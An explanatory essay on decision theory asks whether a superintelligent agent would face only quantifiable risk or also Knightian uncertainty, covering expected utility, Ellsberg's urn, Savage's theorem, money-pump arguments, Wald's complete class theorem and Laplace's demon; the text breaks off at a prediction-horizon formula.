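# Whether a superintelligent agent would face only risk or also uncertainty without known probabilities

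## Risk, uncertainty and the assumption made about advanced AI

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choices. Decision theorists have long distinguished risk from Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight. Under risk, the agent knows the possible outcomes of each act and the probability of each outcome, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. Under Knightian uncertainty, no single set of probabilities is known or warranted. Much theoretical writing about advanced AI models the machine as an agent that always has probabilities to act on, so every decision it faces looks like a decision under risk.

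It is an open question whether a superintelligence would face only risk. A superintelligence here means an agent that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but is still subject to physical law and finite resources. It is not omniscient, so many events would surprise it. This does not settle the question, because a gambler who knows the odds of a roulette wheel cannot predict the next spin either, and still faces only risk.

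### Expected utility

Suppose a farmer must either harvest today or wait a week for the crop to ripen. These two options are the acts. Whether a storm comes is the state of the world, which the farmer does not control, and the list of states the farmer considers (storm, no storm) is the state space. Each act combined with each state yields an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. Let harvesting today be worth 60 whatever the weather, and let waiting be worth 100 if the week stays dry and 10 if a storm comes. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, each weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it:

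EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), with the sum running over all states s.

If the probability of a storm is 0.3, waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, which is higher than the 60 from harvesting today. At a probability of 0.5, waiting has an expected utility of only 55, so harvesting today is better. If p is the probability of a storm, the two acts have equal expected utility when 100 − 90p = 60, so p = 4/9, or about 0.44.

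The theory began with the distinction between utility and money, which Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 solution of the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2ⁿ if the first head comes on toss n. Each n adds (1/2)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli's answer was that people weigh the utility of the prizes, not their cash value. If utility grows with the logarithm of the prize, for instance, the gamble is worth the same as a sure $4.

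John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in 1944 by proving that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The probabilities in their gambles were given. The economist Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that their theorem fits most naturally in a casino, where each event has a long-run frequency. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to events that have no such frequency, such as the outcome of a horse race.

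### Knight, Keynes and the missing probabilities

Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, where he explained profit as the reward for successful action under uncertainty. He used "risk" for "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and "uncertainty" for what cannot be measured. A summary quoted in the essay *Risk and uncertainty* illustrates his three types of situation with modern cases. One can calculate the chance that a fair die shows a six without rolling it, and estimate the rate of wrong diagnoses in cancer screening from records. But there is no large class of similar cases from which to estimate the danger from a new kind of virus or the consequences of a military intervention. Knight counted the first two types as risk and only the third as uncertainty.

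John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year and approached the question from philosophy. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2024), quotes an account in which Keynes eventually located uncertainty in the weight of the evidence behind a probability, while Knight located it in the probability itself. In his best-known lines on the subject, which Sunstein dates to 1921 but which come from a 1937 article, Keynes says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead are uncertain in the full sense, and of such matters he writes, "We simply do not know." The philosopher Jon Elster later gave a sharper example, also in Sunstein's essay. A political scientist could, if pressed, assign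 a probability to Norway being a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubted that anyone would think of acting on it.

In such cases, an agent may face ambiguity, where it knows the possible states but not their probabilities, or unawareness, where some possible states or outcomes have not occurred to it. The farmer would face ambiguity after moving to a valley with no weather records. The possible states would still be storm and no storm, but the farmer could say only that the probability of a storm is between 0.2 and 0.6. Waiting would then have an expected utility between 46 and 82, and harvesting would have 60, so the formula alone could not determine which is better. Unawareness would be the problem if a fungus unknown in the farmer's old district destroyed the crop on the fourth day. The farmer would have assigned the fungus no probability, because it was not in the state space.

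Writers use these terms differently. Sunstein uses "Knightian uncertainty" only when the outcomes can be identified, and "ignorance" when they cannot. Binmore observes that economists now often treat ambiguity as a synonym for Knightian uncertainty, although Knight's notion was broad enough to include an agent whose beliefs are not probabilities at all. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a paper on decisions made with AI assistance, Benk and Sokol (2026) reserve "uncertainty" for ill-defined situations in which states and consequences are neither known nor knowable. They treat ambiguity as a gap that more information could in principle close. In this section, Knightian uncertainty covers both ambiguity and unawareness.

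Some authors think the contrast between risk and uncertainty is a matter of degree. Even Sunstein, who defends Knight, describes a continuum on which an agent who knows only that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2% is practically facing risk, while one who knows only that it lies between 1% and 99% is close to pure uncertainty. *Risk and uncertainty* goes further and rejects any sharp division. It argues that nobody knows a probability with complete certainty, since even a die that looks fair may have worn unevenly, and that nobody is wholly ignorant of one either. For example, anyone told that a new virus will kill either between zero and a million people, or between a trillion and a trillion plus one million, can pick the likelier range.

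That argument refutes a strict dichotomy. It does less to show that a usable number is always available, because the virus example only ranks two very different possibilities, and many probabilities are compatible with that ranking. The farmer's choice depends on whether the range of plausible values straddles 4/9. A range from 0.1 to 0.3 settles the choice as well as a single number would, while a much narrower range from 0.43 to 0.46 does not, though the choice then matters little. Unawareness also fits badly on the scale, since an agent assigns no range at all to an event it has never thought of. The essay reasonably treats such unknowns as a common reason why an estimate is flimsy, but an agent has to suspect a gap in its list of possibilities before it can widen its estimates to allow for it.

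### What it would mean to know a probability

By definition, an agent faces risk only if it knows the probabilities, and most of the difficulty is in saying what counts as knowing them. Binmore distinguishes three interpretations of probability, and the question of whether a superintelligent agent would face only risk has a different answer under each.

On the objective interpretation, a probability is a long-run frequency or, in a related view, a physical chance, which is a property of a die or a radioactive atom that exists regardless of anyone's opinion. A superintelligence could measure the bias of a roulette wheel more accurately than any casino, and it would surely find useful statistics where humans see only unique events. But an event that happens only once has no long-run frequency to learn. If single events do have physical chances, the agent would still need some way to find them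 out. So in this sense a superintelligent agent would face risk in some decisions but not in others, depending on the world as well as the agent's abilities.

A probability can also measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. Philosophers call this logical probability because, like a truth of logic, it would be the same for everyone. Two people with identical evidence who gave different probabilities for life elsewhere in the universe could not both be right. If evidence always fixed exactly one number, a good enough reasoner could in principle work it out, and would face only risk in any decision whose possibilities it had listed. If some evidence supports only a range of probabilities, even a superintelligent agent could not narrow that range without more evidence, because the evidence itself determines the range's width. Binmore doubts that a workable theory of rational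 belief can be built from single probabilities alone. Others disagree, and on this interpretation of probability, whether the agent would face uncertainty as well as risk depends on who is right.

In the remaining interpretation, which is subjective, a probability is a credence, meaning an agent's degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how an observer could infer an agent's credences from the bets it accepts. An agent with a complete and consistent set of credences has a number for every event on its list, and if it can inspect its own beliefs, it knows those numbers. Such an agent would face only risk, almost by definition. Milton Friedman took this position about people, arguing that we may treat them "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The economists Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley conceded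 that nobody knows the true objective probabilities, and concluded that Knight's distinction was sterile because probability is simply degree of belief.

Showing that a consistent agent has definite credences establishes little, because those credences can be wrong. Binmore's example is a gambler, Alice, who feels lucky and bets on roulette in a perfectly consistent way. Her bets reveal a definite credence for every slot on the wheel, and the credences are wrong even though they satisfy the consistency conditions. Sunstein makes the same point with his two Labradors, whose reactions to cars and strangers also reveal something like subjective probabilities, though nobody would infer that dogs never face uncertainty. To tie credence to chance, David Lewis proposed in 1980 that a rational agent's credence in an event should equal the event's chance when the agent knows that chance. Binmore objects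 that this is an extra demand, which does not follow from consistency. The principle also does not apply to the cases at issue, where the chance is unknown or does not exist.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg popularized an experiment that separates risk from ambiguity. In the version that Binmore uses, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, sets out four bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random, each of which pays one dollar or nothing. Red has probability 1/3, so if white has probability w, black has probability 2/3 − w.

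| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| J | red | 1/3 |
| K | black | 2/3 − w |
| L | black or white | 2/3 |
| M | red or white | 1/3 + w |

Ellsberg predicted that most people would prefer J to K and also L to M, and in experiments with this design a majority usually has. Each preference is natural by itself, since J and L offer a known chance of winning and K and M do not. But an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers J to K only if 1/3 is greater than 2/3 − w, which means w is greater than 1/3. It prefers L to M only if 2/3 is greater than 1/3 + w, which means w is less than 1/3, so it cannot have both preferences. Risk aversion about money does not explain them either, because every bet has the same two prizes, and any utility function that ranks a dollar above nothing leads to the same contradiction.

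The three senses of probability also differ in the urn case. The balls are already inside, so the chance of drawing white is a definite number, k/30 for some whole number k between 0 and 20, but the agent does not know which. The evidence fixes the probabilities of red and of not-red, but it only limits the probability of white to between 0 and 2/3. Under the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities where there is no reason to favour one possibility over another, the evidence supports exactly 1/3, though Sunstein calls that principle arbitrary. The agent's credence can be anywhere in the range. An agent that settled on 1/3 would be indifferent between J and K and between L and M, and would never fall into Ellsberg's pattern, but it would know no more about the contents of the urn than before.

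How people behave with such urns is less settled than the paradox's fame suggests. Binmore and colleagues replaced the urn with decks of cards and varied the share of red until each subject was indifferent between J and K, then did the same for L and M. Someone with a single probability for each colour should switch at the same share of red both times, and someone who follows the principle of insufficient reason, treating black and white as equally likely, should switch at one third. The experimenters had expected a theory of ambiguity aversion to explain the results, but the principle of insufficient reason did substantially better than its rivals, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. They had taken special care to allay suspicion about the decks, and Binmore later judged that the crucial factor is whether subjects suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw.

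The human results matter less for a superintelligent agent than the structure of the problem. Such an agent might weigh the urn, or learn who filled it and how, but without such information it could not work out the number of white balls by reasoning alone. Experiments on people cannot show whether it should then still act on a single probability, because that is a question about rationality.

### The assumption about advanced AI

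The idea that an intelligent machine is an expected utility maximizer has several sources, and they claim different things.

The most general statement comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that all tasks that require intelligence "can naturally be formulated as a maximization of some expected utility". Naudé quotes the sentence to explain why expected utility theory attracts AI researchers. It means that any such task can be put in this form using some utility function and some probability distribution, but not that the agent knows the distribution. Hutter writes that decision theory formally solves the agent's problem *if* the true distribution over environments is known. He allows the distribution to represent either an environment that behaves randomly or the agent's partial information about which deterministic environment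 it is in.

Where the distribution is unknown, Hutter substitutes a universal one, adapted from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction to cover an agent that acts as well as predicts. He assumes only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later survey of the work, describes the model as having an advantage over ordinary Bayesian statistics because it leaves no choice of prior, the probabilities an agent holds before considering a body of evidence. Hutter also reports that, for pure prediction, the universal distribution converges rapidly on the true one. This is the closest any of these authors comes to saying that an ideal agent would end up with objectively correct probabilities. The result concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run, and it depends on the assumption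 that the environment's distribution is computable.

In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) write that AI researchers are trying to construct a "synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. Parkes and Wellman call that agent mythical, and they review progress towards this "new species of machine". Researchers can pursue such an aim without achieving it, and the description does not specify where the machine's probabilities would come from. Economists usually assume that homo economicus acts on subjective probabilities.

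Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher whose argument about self-improving machines has shaped much of the later discussion of AI risk. The abstract of his 2007 paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, states that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that arises from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Omohundro (2008) added that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A system that can redesign itself will look for changes that serve its goals better, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) states that "Any irrationalities in a system are opportunities for self-improvement". A system with sufficient power should then approximate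 the best rational behaviour "for its level of resources".

That last phrase means that Omohundro's agent is as rational as its resources allow. More resources bring it closer to the ideal, but he does not claim that they give it the true probability of every event. His account of rationality includes Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own. Removing irrationality from a set of credences makes them coherent, and Alice's credences at the roulette table are coherent.

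The argument for convergence also has a gap. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, accepts that other agents or the environment can exploit an agent whose decisions do not fit expected utility, and that such an agent will predictably lose assets for no gain in certain circumstances. But the theorem behind this does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. Some humans have no wish to remake themselves that way, and the critique treats them either as evidence against Omohundro or as a sign that his idea of self-improvement is too narrow. The objection weakens the prediction but does not refute it, because a machine that is built to pursue goals and can rewrite its own code has more motive and more means than a person to remove exploitable inconsistencies.

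Naudé accepts much of this picture but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that machines may resemble homo economicus more closely than people do, but that building them on expected utility theory restricts them to "small worlds", problems in which someone can examine every contingency in advance. This limits where the theory applies, but not necessarily what AI systems can do. A system may act well in an open-ended setting even if its behaviour there does not maximize expected utility under any probability distribution.

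People who model advanced AI in this way mostly claim that it would act consistently on some probabilities and revise them as evidence came in. Few claim outright that it would know the objective probabilities of everything that matters to it. Concluding that it would face only risk therefore requires a further premise. One possible premise is that consistent credences are all the knowledge of probabilities that risk requires, which makes the conclusion nearly true by definition. The other is that a sufficiently intelligent agent's credences would come to match the chances or the evidence. This is a substantive claim about learning, and it could be false even for an agent that never made a mistake in reasoning.

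## The argument that a rational agent always acts as if it had probabilities

Few decisions outside games of chance come with known probabilities. The case for modelling an ideal agent as though it had them anyway rests on mathematical results from the 1940s and 1950s about the agent's preferences rather than its knowledge. If those preferences meet certain conditions, the agent chooses exactly as if it assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every outcome, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. Showing that a capable agent's preferences would meet these conditions takes a separate argument. The usual one is that otherwise the agent would needlessly lose things it values.

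### Gambles with known odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived only the utilities. Their agent compares lotteries, each of which gives a known probability to each of several prizes. The farmer who must harvest today or wait for the crop to ripen, for example, ranks a ripe crop above an early one and an early one above a ruined one. This ranking does not show how far apart the three are in value. To measure that, we can offer the farmer either an early crop for certain or a lottery between a ripe crop and a ruined one, and raise the chance of the ripe crop until the farmer has no preference. If this happens at a chance of 5/9, and we set the utility of the ripe crop at 100 and the ruined one at 10, the early crop has a utility of 5/9 × 100 + 4/9 × 10 = 60. The end points are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer, but once they are chosen, the farmer's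 preferences determine every utility in between.

This method works only if the farmer values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent does so exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of some third prize does not change which one the agent prefers.

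Some people reject continuity because they would not accept any chance of death, however small, to gain $10. But the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing it carries a small chance of death.

Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that the theorem holds for subjective as well as objective probabilities, but only if the agent already has exact ones.

### Savage's theorem

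Savage started without probabilities. In his theory an act is simply an assignment of an outcome to every state, and the agent ranks acts directly. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, concerns four acts and an event E:

| Act | Outcome if E occurs | Outcome if E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Suppose acts f and g differ only if event E occurs, and otherwise both give outcome Z. Acts f′ and g′ are the same as f and g, respectively, except that both give W instead of Z. The agent's preference between f and g can depend only on what happens if E occurs, so replacing Z with W should not change it. If the agent finds g at least as good as f, it must therefore also find g′ at least as good as f′.

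The sure-thing principle rules out the choices Ellsberg predicted people would make when betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Bets J (on red) and K (on black) both lose if the ball is white, while M (on red or white) and L (on black or white) both win. If the ball is not white, M pays the same as J, and L the same as K. An agent that prefers J to K must therefore prefer M to L, but Ellsberg predicted that people would prefer J to K and L to M. Under the principle, an agent cannot avoid a bet merely because its chance of winning is unknown.

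Savage's other axioms, except completeness, are less controversial as demands on rationality. The agent's preferences must be complete and transitive. Its ranking of two outcomes must not depend on the state in which they occur. If it would rather stake a prize on a storm than on a dry week, it must not change its mind when the prize changes. It must also prefer at least one act to another. Finally, there must be events so improbable that changing an act's outcome in one of them, however good or bad the new outcome, does not reverse a preference. A long enough series of coin tosses provides such events.

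Savage inferred an agent's beliefs from its bets. If an agent is at least as willing to stake a prize on a storm as on some other event, it considers the storm at least as probable. Coin tosses turn these comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose a farmer is equally willing to bet on any of them. If the farmer would rather bet on a storm than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on a storm, the farmer's probability for a storm lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses narrow the interval.

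The theorem states that if an agent satisfies all the axioms, exactly one probability function over the states can be combined with a utility function so that expected utility ranks acts as the agent does. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. So if the farmer in the valley without weather records had preferences that satisfied the axioms, those preferences would reveal an exact probability. That probability would describe the farmer's choices without adding to anyone's knowledge of the valley.

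A result this strong requires the agent to rank a very large number of acts. Savage needed every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which means 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acts with only ten states and three outcomes. Many of these acts are absurd, such as Thoma's example of an act that brings the agent great happiness in every state, even one in which the apocalypse comes tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension in the theory. An outcome's description must include everything that matters about it, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather", so that its value doesn't depend on the state. But the agent must then also have preferences about an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

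Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids such acts by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, so the agent needs to rank only the propositions it considers possible. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem, which no longer yields a unique probability function. Two functions can fit the same preferences but disagree about which of two propositions is more probable. The philosopher James Joyce showed that extra conditions on the agent's beliefs restore uniqueness. These theorems therefore yield exact probabilities only under strong assumptions about either the acts or the beliefs.

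### Sure losses

An agent might understand Savage's axioms and still see no reason to obey them. Exploitation arguments are meant to give it a reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, collects several of these arguments in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI.

The classic argument imagines a bookmaker who buys and sells tickets at prices equal to its credences. Each ticket pays $1 if a given event occurs. Suppose the bookmaker prices a storm at $0.60 and no storm at $0.70. A customer can sell it one ticket of each kind for $1.30 and will owe it $1 in return, so the bookmaker loses $0.30 whether or not there is a storm. If the prices were $0.30 and $0.50, the customer could buy both tickets for $0.80 and collect $1. The bookmaker avoids a sure loss only if the two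 prices add up to $1.

A similar argument covers conditional probabilities. Suppose the bookmaker prices a ticket on a storm at $0.60 and a ticket on a flood given a storm at $0.70, refunding the second if there is no storm. A ticket on both a storm and a flood should cost 0.60 × 0.70 = $0.42, but the bookmaker charges $0.20. A customer sells the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. If there is no storm, the customer gains $6 − $2 = $4. If there is a storm, the customer gains $1 whether or not there is a flood.

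Such arguments assume that the agent will buy and sell each bet at a single price. But a bookmaker might pay at most $0.20 for a ticket worth $1 if there is a storm, and charge at least $0.60 for one. These prices would not reveal an exact probability for a storm. If it also paid at most $0.40 for a ticket on no storm and charged at least $0.80, nobody could use these bets to force a sure loss on it.

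Other arguments apply to preferences. Yudkowsky borrows one from Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so will keep paying for taxis from one city to the next. Exploiting someone who violates independence takes a subtler scheme. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first with every chance of winning halved, so these preferences violate independence.

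Yudkowsky turns this into a loss with a switch and a coin. The switch starts at a certain $1 million and can be moved to a 90% chance of $5 million. A coin toss then decides whether the player gets the selected option or nothing. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, prefers the second, and pays a penny to move the switch. If the player wins the toss, the certain million looks better again, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back. If the player loses the toss, the first penny was wasted. A player who foresaw this could leave the switch alone, but would then give up the gamble that looked better before the toss.

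### From sure losses to advanced AI

Applied to AI, the argument is that a sufficiently advanced system will not waste resources like this, so it will act as if it were maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky grants that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but argues that humans may be unable to spot the inconsistencies that remain in a powerful machine, in which case it would look to them like an expected utility maximizer.

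For this to work, every axiom needs its own exploitation argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster and also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of it. The penny buys a lower risk in both cases, odd as this may look, and a machine that regarded the disaster as infinitely bad would have good reason to pay. The lack of an argument for continuity weakens the case only to a limited extent, because decision theorists have formal models that don't require continuity, although these models constrain an agent's behaviour less.

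Completeness matters more here, because an agent without exact probabilities is likely to violate it. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) distinguishes indifference between two options from a preferential gap between them. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if a dollar is added to the egg. Missing probabilities can also create preferential gaps. The farmer without weather records cannot rank waiting against harvesting today, and still cannot if the value of harvesting today rises from 60 to 61.

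The exploitation argument for completeness uses an option A, a slightly worse version A−, and an option B that the agent cannot rank against either. The agent might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off, but its preferences do not require these swaps. Thornley describes a policy that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent refuses A−. Thornley proves that an agent following this policy never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. The result also weakens the case for the other axioms, since Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness.

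A defender can answer that an agent always has to choose something, so if preferences are just dispositions to choose, they are complete by definition. But under Thornley's policy, those dispositions depend on the past. An agent that has turned down A will choose B over A−, but if offered only B and A−, it may take A−. No single ranking of the three options fits both choices. An observer could restore consistency by treating "A− after turning down A" as a different outcome from plain A−, but with enough freedom in describing outcomes, any behaviour maximizes some expected utility. For example, someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back is consistent if an apple on Wednesday counts as a different outcome from an apple on Monday. The claim about AI therefore has content only if it comes with limits on what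 the machine might value.

Critics also doubt that an advanced system would avoid every sure loss. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and three directors with consistent rankings can produce a majority for X over Y, for Y over Z and for Z over X. Firms in competitive markets tolerate this, presumably because they rarely lose much by it. A weakness in an agent's preferences does harm only when circumstances trigger it or an adversary exploits it, and an adversary can often use fraud or threats instead, which work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom. Removing the weakness also takes computation that the agent could put to better use.

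The best reply is that a highly capable AI will plausibly be closer to an expected utility maximizer than a less capable one, especially in its dealings with people, though it may not satisfy the axioms perfectly. Developers, competition and AI systems that help build their successors will all tend to remove defects that lead to losses, starting with those that show up often or that someone can exploit. This reply is weakest for rare and unprecedented decisions, where there have been few chances to find inconsistencies and where Knightian uncertainty is most likely to arise.

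### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky says his examples are illustrations and the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. The theorem compares policies by what each achieves in every possible state, and it involves no bookmakers or adversaries.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose there are two states. Act A yields 10 units of utility in the first and 0 in the second, act B yields 0 and 10, and act C yields the same amount in both. If the first state has probability p, A has an expected utility of 10p and B has 10(1 − p).

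| Act | First state | Second state | Best if C pays 4 | Best if C pays 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | p from 0.5 to 1 | p from 0.6 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 | p from 0 to 0.5 | p from 0 to 0.4 |
| C | 4 or 6 | 4 or 6 | never | p from 0.4 to 0.6 |

When C pays 4, it is not the best choice under any probability, because at least one of A and B always has an expected utility of 5 or more. Neither A nor B dominates C, since each pays 0 in one of the states, but a mixture of them does. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected utility of 5 in each state, compared with 4 from C. When C pays 6, no mixture of A and B dominates it, and it is the best choice under a range of probabilities.

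The theorem generalizes this match between being undominated and being best under some probability. On a graph with the first state's payoff on one axis and the second state's on the other, the mixtures of A and B form a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The point (4, 4) lies below the line and (6, 6) lies above it. Through any undominated point, one can draw a line with none of the available options beyond it, and the slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two states. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are probabilities under which the option is best. The set of options has a corner at (6, 6), so lines of many slopes fit there, corresponding to values of p from 0.4 to 0.6.

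Wald's theorem also covers agents that observe something before they act. Such an agent follows a decision rule, which assigns an act to each possible observation. Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any rule there is one that is best under some prior and has no greater expected loss in any state. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives an exact version for finite problems, in which a rule is undominated if and only if it is best under some prior that gives every state a positive probability. A farmer who chooses between two acts after checking a barometer with ten possible readings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules to choose from. The farmer can easily find the best rule under a given prior by updating the prior on each reading separately and picking the best act for it.

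This argument is stronger than the bookmaker's, because an agent with a dominated policy has a better one available even if nobody is trying to exploit it. But the agent must be willing to value a coin toss at its expected utility, even though the toss between A and B may leave it with 0 when C would have given it 4. The theorem therefore assumes at least one device with known odds. Thornley adds that the theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot be used to prove that an agent must have them.

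The theorem also does not determine which prior to hold. When C pays 6, all three acts are undominated, even though A yields 1 on average and B yields 9 if the first state has a chance of 0.1. Rougier also warns that an agent that learns its choice is dominated should not switch to just any undominated one. When C pays 4, C is dominated and A is not, but an agent that switched from C to A would get 4 less in the second state. Rougier notes that statisticians still rely heavily on maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable, although Charles Stein showed that another method dominates it in some standard problems.

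### Acting as if, and being right

An agent can act as if it had a probability without having one in any other sense. Suppose an agent chooses C at 6 only because C has the best worst case. It behaves like someone whose probability for the first state is between 0.4 and 0.6, although it never considered how likely that state was. Yudkowsky makes the same point about prices. Suppose a hospital administrator funds every treatment that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and none that costs more than $600,000. The administrator acts as if a life had a price of $510,000, or just as well $590,000, but need not have any figure in mind.

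Savage's theorem narrows such a range to a single number, but only within one way of describing the agent. Thoma explains that the theorem lets an observer represent the agent as an expected utility maximizer, but doesn't rule out other representations. Showing that the probabilities in this one are the agent's actual beliefs takes a further argument. Some theorists see no need for that argument because they regard probabilities and utilities as just a convenient summary of preferences. On their view, telling an agent to maximize expected utility means telling it to have preferences that satisfy the axioms.

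Even if the probabilities are real beliefs, they may be wrong, as the gambler Alice's were at the roulette table. Exploitation arguments do not rule out this kind of error. A bookmaker that prices a storm at $0.10 and a dry week at $0.90 is safe from a sure loss, but a customer who knows that the true frequency of storms is 30% can buy storm tickets and gain an average of $0.20 on each. A sensible bookmaker would treat a rush to buy as evidence and raise the price. Such learning can bring credences closer to the truth, but consistency alone does not guarantee a prior from which the bookmaker will learn the right thing.

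### What the results presuppose

The agent in these theorems starts with a full state space, which Savage took to cover everything that might matter to the agent. Thoma imagines someone deciding whether to live on a boat for a year, using a decision table that lists only whether the boat is seaworthy. This person could maximize expected utility correctly over that table and still choose badly, because it leaves out whether the money will last. Savage thought his theory suitable only for problems limited enough to survey in advance.

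Savage's theorem also requires complete preferences, which makes the argument circular for an agent that lacks probabilities. The farmer without weather records may be unable to rank harvesting against waiting because the exact probability is missing, yet the theorem would derive that probability from the ranking. Many decision theorists require only that the agent could complete its preferences without breaking the other axioms. As Thoma notes, the theorem then generally yields a family of probability functions instead of one.

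Any set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms implies a prior, but this is little help to someone who has not yet formed those preferences. The designer of a machine cannot infer its prior from choices it has not made, so either the designer or the machine needs some other basis for the first probabilities.

The agent also needs enough computation to keep its bets consistent. Three hundred yes-or-no facts define 2³⁰⁰ possible states (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each additional fact doubles the total. Structure among the facts can make the task much easier, but a fully consistent agent must still respect every logical relation among the events it bets on, including relations it has not yet worked out.

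Finally, the state must not depend on what the agent chooses or how it reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker who divides the states by how long they will live. If smoking is more enjoyable at any given length of life, it is the better choice in every state, even though it makes a shorter life more likely. The smoker can fix this by redefining the states as ways the body might react to smoke, but must already know which facts the choice doesn't affect. That is harder when the relevant fact is what another agent expects this one to do, because the other agent may base its expectation on the same reasoning that the first uses to decide.

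## Unpredictable events that still have probabilities

An agent can be unable to predict an event and still face only risk, like the gambler at the roulette wheel. Arguments that a superintelligence could not foresee the future therefore do not settle whether it would face Knightian uncertainty, since some unpredictable events have well-known probabilities and others may have none.

### Laplace's intelligence

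In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all these data. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". It would give every event a probability of 0 or 1, so it would face neither risk nor Knightian uncertainty.

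In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply to Laplace. They allow a superintelligence unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by physical law, so the limits they find also apply to an agent with finite resources. Laplace's intelligence, they argue, needs exact data. Even if the exact present determines the future, an approximate description of the present may not determine the future even approximately. Every instrument has finite precision (the best measurement they cite, of the electron's magnetic moment, has nine significant digits), and outside forces disturb every system a little. These small errors stay small in most everyday situations but grow exponentially in a chaotic system.

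### The prediction horizon

Suppose an agent measures a chaotic system with an initial error δ₀, and the error after time t is δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

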